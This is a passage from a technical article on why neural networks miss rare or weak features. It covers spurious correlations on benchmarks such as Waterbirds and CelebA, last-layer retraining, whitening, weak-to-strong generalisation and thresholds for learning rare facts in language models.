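| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxicity of a comment (CivilComments) | Mention of a group such as women or Muslims | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

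The frozen layers therefore contained useful features that the original last layer had underused. Overall accuracy fell because the spurious features help when the proportions stay the same.

Another experiment supports this reading. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images that included mismatched backgrounds, but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network's output for a whole image was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This means it processed the two almost independently, and the background often contributed more to the output.

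Specialised training methods seem to work largely by changing the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer of both networks changed these figures to 91.1% and 90%. Spectral decoupling's large gain on CelebA may have a similar cause, since retraining the last layer gives at least as large a gain without changing the features.

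### How far this limits the starvation account

These results show that poor worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to infer gradient starvation. Whether they are also evidence against starvation depends on where the useful features came from and how well the spurious feature classified the training examples.

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from pretraining on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fitted only a new last layer, and reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the other layers on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. Because the network already had these features, gradient starvation during Waterbirds training could hardly have prevented it from learning them.

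Kirichenko and colleagues reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds when they retrained the last layer of a network that had not been pretrained. This fits the starvation account, but the training set has only 4,795 images, and a network might fail to learn to recognize the birds from so few images even if the backgrounds were plain.

The starvation account also predicts the result on CelebA, although that result looks like better evidence against it. A network that started from random weights reached 85.0% on the worst group after last-layer retraining, so it had learned hair colour from the CelebA images alone. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and women with other hair colours make up 44%, and gender cannot separate these two groups. Their example weights therefore stay high until the network learns hair colour. Gender makes hair colour redundant for almost none of the women, and mainly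 biases the network against classifying men as blond.

The joined images of digits and photographs give a cleaner test, because the networks start from random weights and the researchers control how often the digit agrees with the label. When the digit agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could tell cars from trucks almost as accurately as a network trained on the photographs alone. When the digit always agreed, the new layer's accuracy was about the same as the 61.4% reached by a new layer on a network trained only on digits, so the network had learned little or nothing about cars and trucks from the joined images.

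The comparison with the digit-only network matters because features learned for one task can help with another. A network trained only on digits scored 92.1% with a new last layer when the lower half showed a coat or a dress instead of a vehicle. A high score after retraining the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the feature from the training data.

Starvation thus explains missing features best when a simple feature classifies every training example, or when the network memorises the exceptions. With an imperfect simple feature, the usual result may be a delay. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this delay in a simplified model. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

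(2α − 1) × (strength of the spurious feature) > strength of the useful feature

where α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If the spurious feature is twice as strong, the left side is 1.8 times the right at α = 0.95 but only 0.8 times at α = 0.7.

### Balance and size in the last layer

Later work suggests that retraining the last layer is not always enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that, on medical data, the method could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

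Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why last-layer retraining sometimes seemed to work even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both sets from 0.05 to 1, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave a substantial gain only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. A last layer retrained at a given ratio did about as well on the worst group as a whole network trained at that ratio. In these pretrained networks, data balance therefore seems to have affected the last layer much more than the features beneath it.

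The researchers first suspected that retraining helped because it found the maximum-margin classifier. But even after ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer had not converged to that classifier, as expected given the slow logarithmic drift.

*NeuronTune* (2025) proves that, in a linear model, the retrained layer's weight on the spurious feature is proportional to 2c − 1, where c is the share of retraining examples in which that feature agrees with the label. The weight is zero only at c = 0.5. Reducing agreement from 95% to 75% still leaves more than half of the weight.

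The last layer also has its own bias towards large features, because they need only small weights, which weight decay and margin maximisation favour. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this bias by whitening the hidden layer's outputs, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated, and then fitting a new last layer. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without background labels. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words are not an especially large feature there.

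Whitening can amplify a weak feature only if the earlier layers have learned it. It acts on the last layer much as spectral optimisers act on a weight matrix, and both rely on the neglected directions being useful.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A missing feature can also affect other networks that train on labels from the network that lacks it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong student trains on labels from a weaker teacher and becomes more accurate than the teacher. The term comes from experiments with language models that included GPT-4 as a student and the much smaller GPT-2 as a teacher.

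Oh and colleagues prove when this happens for a linear teacher and a two-layer ReLU student. Each example has two signal patches and a noise patch. The signals, which are features in the sense used here, come in two kinds:

- An easy signal is a fixed vector for each class.
- A hard signal is also a vector specific to the class, but its sign is random, so class +1 may show ν or −ν.

A linear model cannot use the hard signal because it gives opposite responses to ν and −ν. The teacher therefore does no better than chance on examples that contain only hard signals. If these examples make up a share p_h of the data, the teacher's error is about p_h/2. A ReLU network can assign some filters to ν and others to −ν, so the student's architecture can classify every example correctly.

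The student learns the hard signals from examples that contain both easy and hard signals. The teacher labels these examples correctly because it recognises the easy signal, so the student can associate the hard signal with the correct label. Examples with only hard signals teach the student little at first, because half their labels are wrong and their gradient contributions cancel. Weak-to-strong learning thus depends on examples in which the signals occur together, and gradient starvation reduces the weight of this same kind of example.

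When data are scarce, the student fits most examples by memorising their noise patches, including those with wrong labels. The outcome depends on

n·p_b²·d·SNR⁴

where p_b is the share of examples with both signals and the SNR is that of the hard signal. Above a constant threshold, the student's error is close to zero. Below a similar threshold, it is at least 0.12·p_h. This is the ReLU threshold of Kou and colleagues with an extra factor of p_b². If p_b halves, the student needs four times as many examples in total, and so twice as many that contain both signals. Under the rule n_k·SNR^q, by contrast, only the number of examples with the feature matters.

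When data are abundant (n·p_b·SNR² well above 1), the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises much noise. If training stops then, the student predicts the true label of every training example, even where the teacher's label is wrong, and its error on new data is close to zero.

Further training can undo this. Suppose every correctly labelled example has margin 5 and every wrongly labelled one has margin −5. A wrong label then has about 150 times the weight of a correct one. Wrong labels occur almost only on examples that contain only hard signals, so they push the student away from the hard signals it has learned. In simulations, Oh and colleagues observed this later decline, but they prove only the early success.

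In those simulations, the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. With 75 training examples, the student fitted every label but did no better than the teacher on new data. With 2,000, it ended up more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfect and then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels. Ignoring constants, n·p_b²·d·SNR⁴ was 0.5 with 75 examples and 13.5 with 2,000, so the results agree with the theorem.

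A test on handwritten digits was less conclusive. Oh and colleagues made the digits 4 to 9 very faint, joined pairs of digits, and asked whether both were odd or both even. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher with 500 examples, but more accurate by 2.4 points with 1,000 and 0.7 points with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the student's accuracy varied between runs by more than 1 point, and by almost 4 points with 500 examples. The hard digits were also faint rather than random in sign, so the experiment tested a different kind of difficulty from the one in the theory.

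### More data and larger models

Adding data of the same kind raises n_k for every view. In the earlier example, a network needed about 125 examples of a view to learn it, so with 10,000 training examples it would miss views that appear in fewer than 1.25% of them. With a million examples, the limit falls to 0.0125%, or one example in 8,000.

How much this helps depends on how many rare views there are. Jiang and colleagues found a long tail of rare features in CIFAR-10. Suppose the most common view appears in 10% of examples, the second in 5%, the third in 3.3% and so on. The network would learn about 8 views from 10,000 examples and about 800 from a million, and rarer views would still fall below the limit. More data can also change which spurious feature a network uses, as in the experiments with digits and watermarks.

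Experiments on language models can test how well networks learn very rare facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's date and place of birth, university, field of study and employer. They tested whether the models could complete these facts.

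A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text, but its accuracy rose steadily once they exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on four times as many biographies, scored near zero at 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Each fact made up a far smaller share of the training text than these percentages, because the biographies covered hundreds of thousands of people.

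Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The learning time was proportional to 1/p, as in the growth law, when biographies made up more than 40% of the text. It rose much faster below that share, probably at least exponentially in 1/p.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. Suppose a fact takes 20 bits to store, comes up once in ten million tokens, and lowers the loss by 20 bits each time. Each bit of capacity used for the fact then lowers the average loss by one ten-millionth of a bit per token. If the same capacity would lower the loss on web text by more, the best model of that size does not store the fact. Larger models gain less from each extra bit used for web text, so their threshold is lower. All the biographies are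 equally common, so they become worth storing at about the same point, which explains the sudden jump.

The language-model results show that rare patterns can stay unlearned at scale, but they do not confirm the cut-off n_k·SNR^q, because the patch theory, unlike the capacity account, assumes ample network capacity. The capacity account also assumes a fully trained model, so it does not directly predict how long learning takes.

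Larger pretrained image networks have better features for rare groups but may still underuse them. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on CelebA, and none exceeded 51% accuracy on the worst group before last-layer retraining. After retraining, networks with higher overall accuracy generally did better on the worst group, and the best reached 92.2%. The best network on satellite images, where the groups were regions of the world, reached only 50.6% on the worst region even after retraining. These networks are small by 2026 standards, so the figures may not apply to the largest current models.

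### When a weak feature is better ignored

Learning a rare fact is a poor use of limited capacity if it displaces something more useful. Gu and colleagues took advantage of this by randomly removing some of the biographies while keeping the total amount of biography text fixed. Each remaining fact then appeared more often, and the models memorised more facts overall than from the full set.

A weak feature may also be spurious, like the dim pixel that Muon used more than SGD did, or mostly noise, which is a risk when whitening amplifies every direction equally. Holstege and colleagues analyse a linear model with one useful feature, one spurious feature and many noise coordinates. In one example, the spurious feature is five times as large as the useful one and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Their formulas give a response after whitening of about 0.97 to the useful feature and 0.02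 to the spurious one.

The response to noise depends on the number of noise coordinates. With twice as many noise coordinates as training examples, the response is typically 0.1 in size. With only 1% more noise coordinates than training examples, it is about 1, as large as the response to the useful feature, and the model misclassifies roughly one new example in six. In that case, some directions have almost no variance in the training data, and whitening magnifies them enormously. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a corrected estimate of the variances that limits the magnification.
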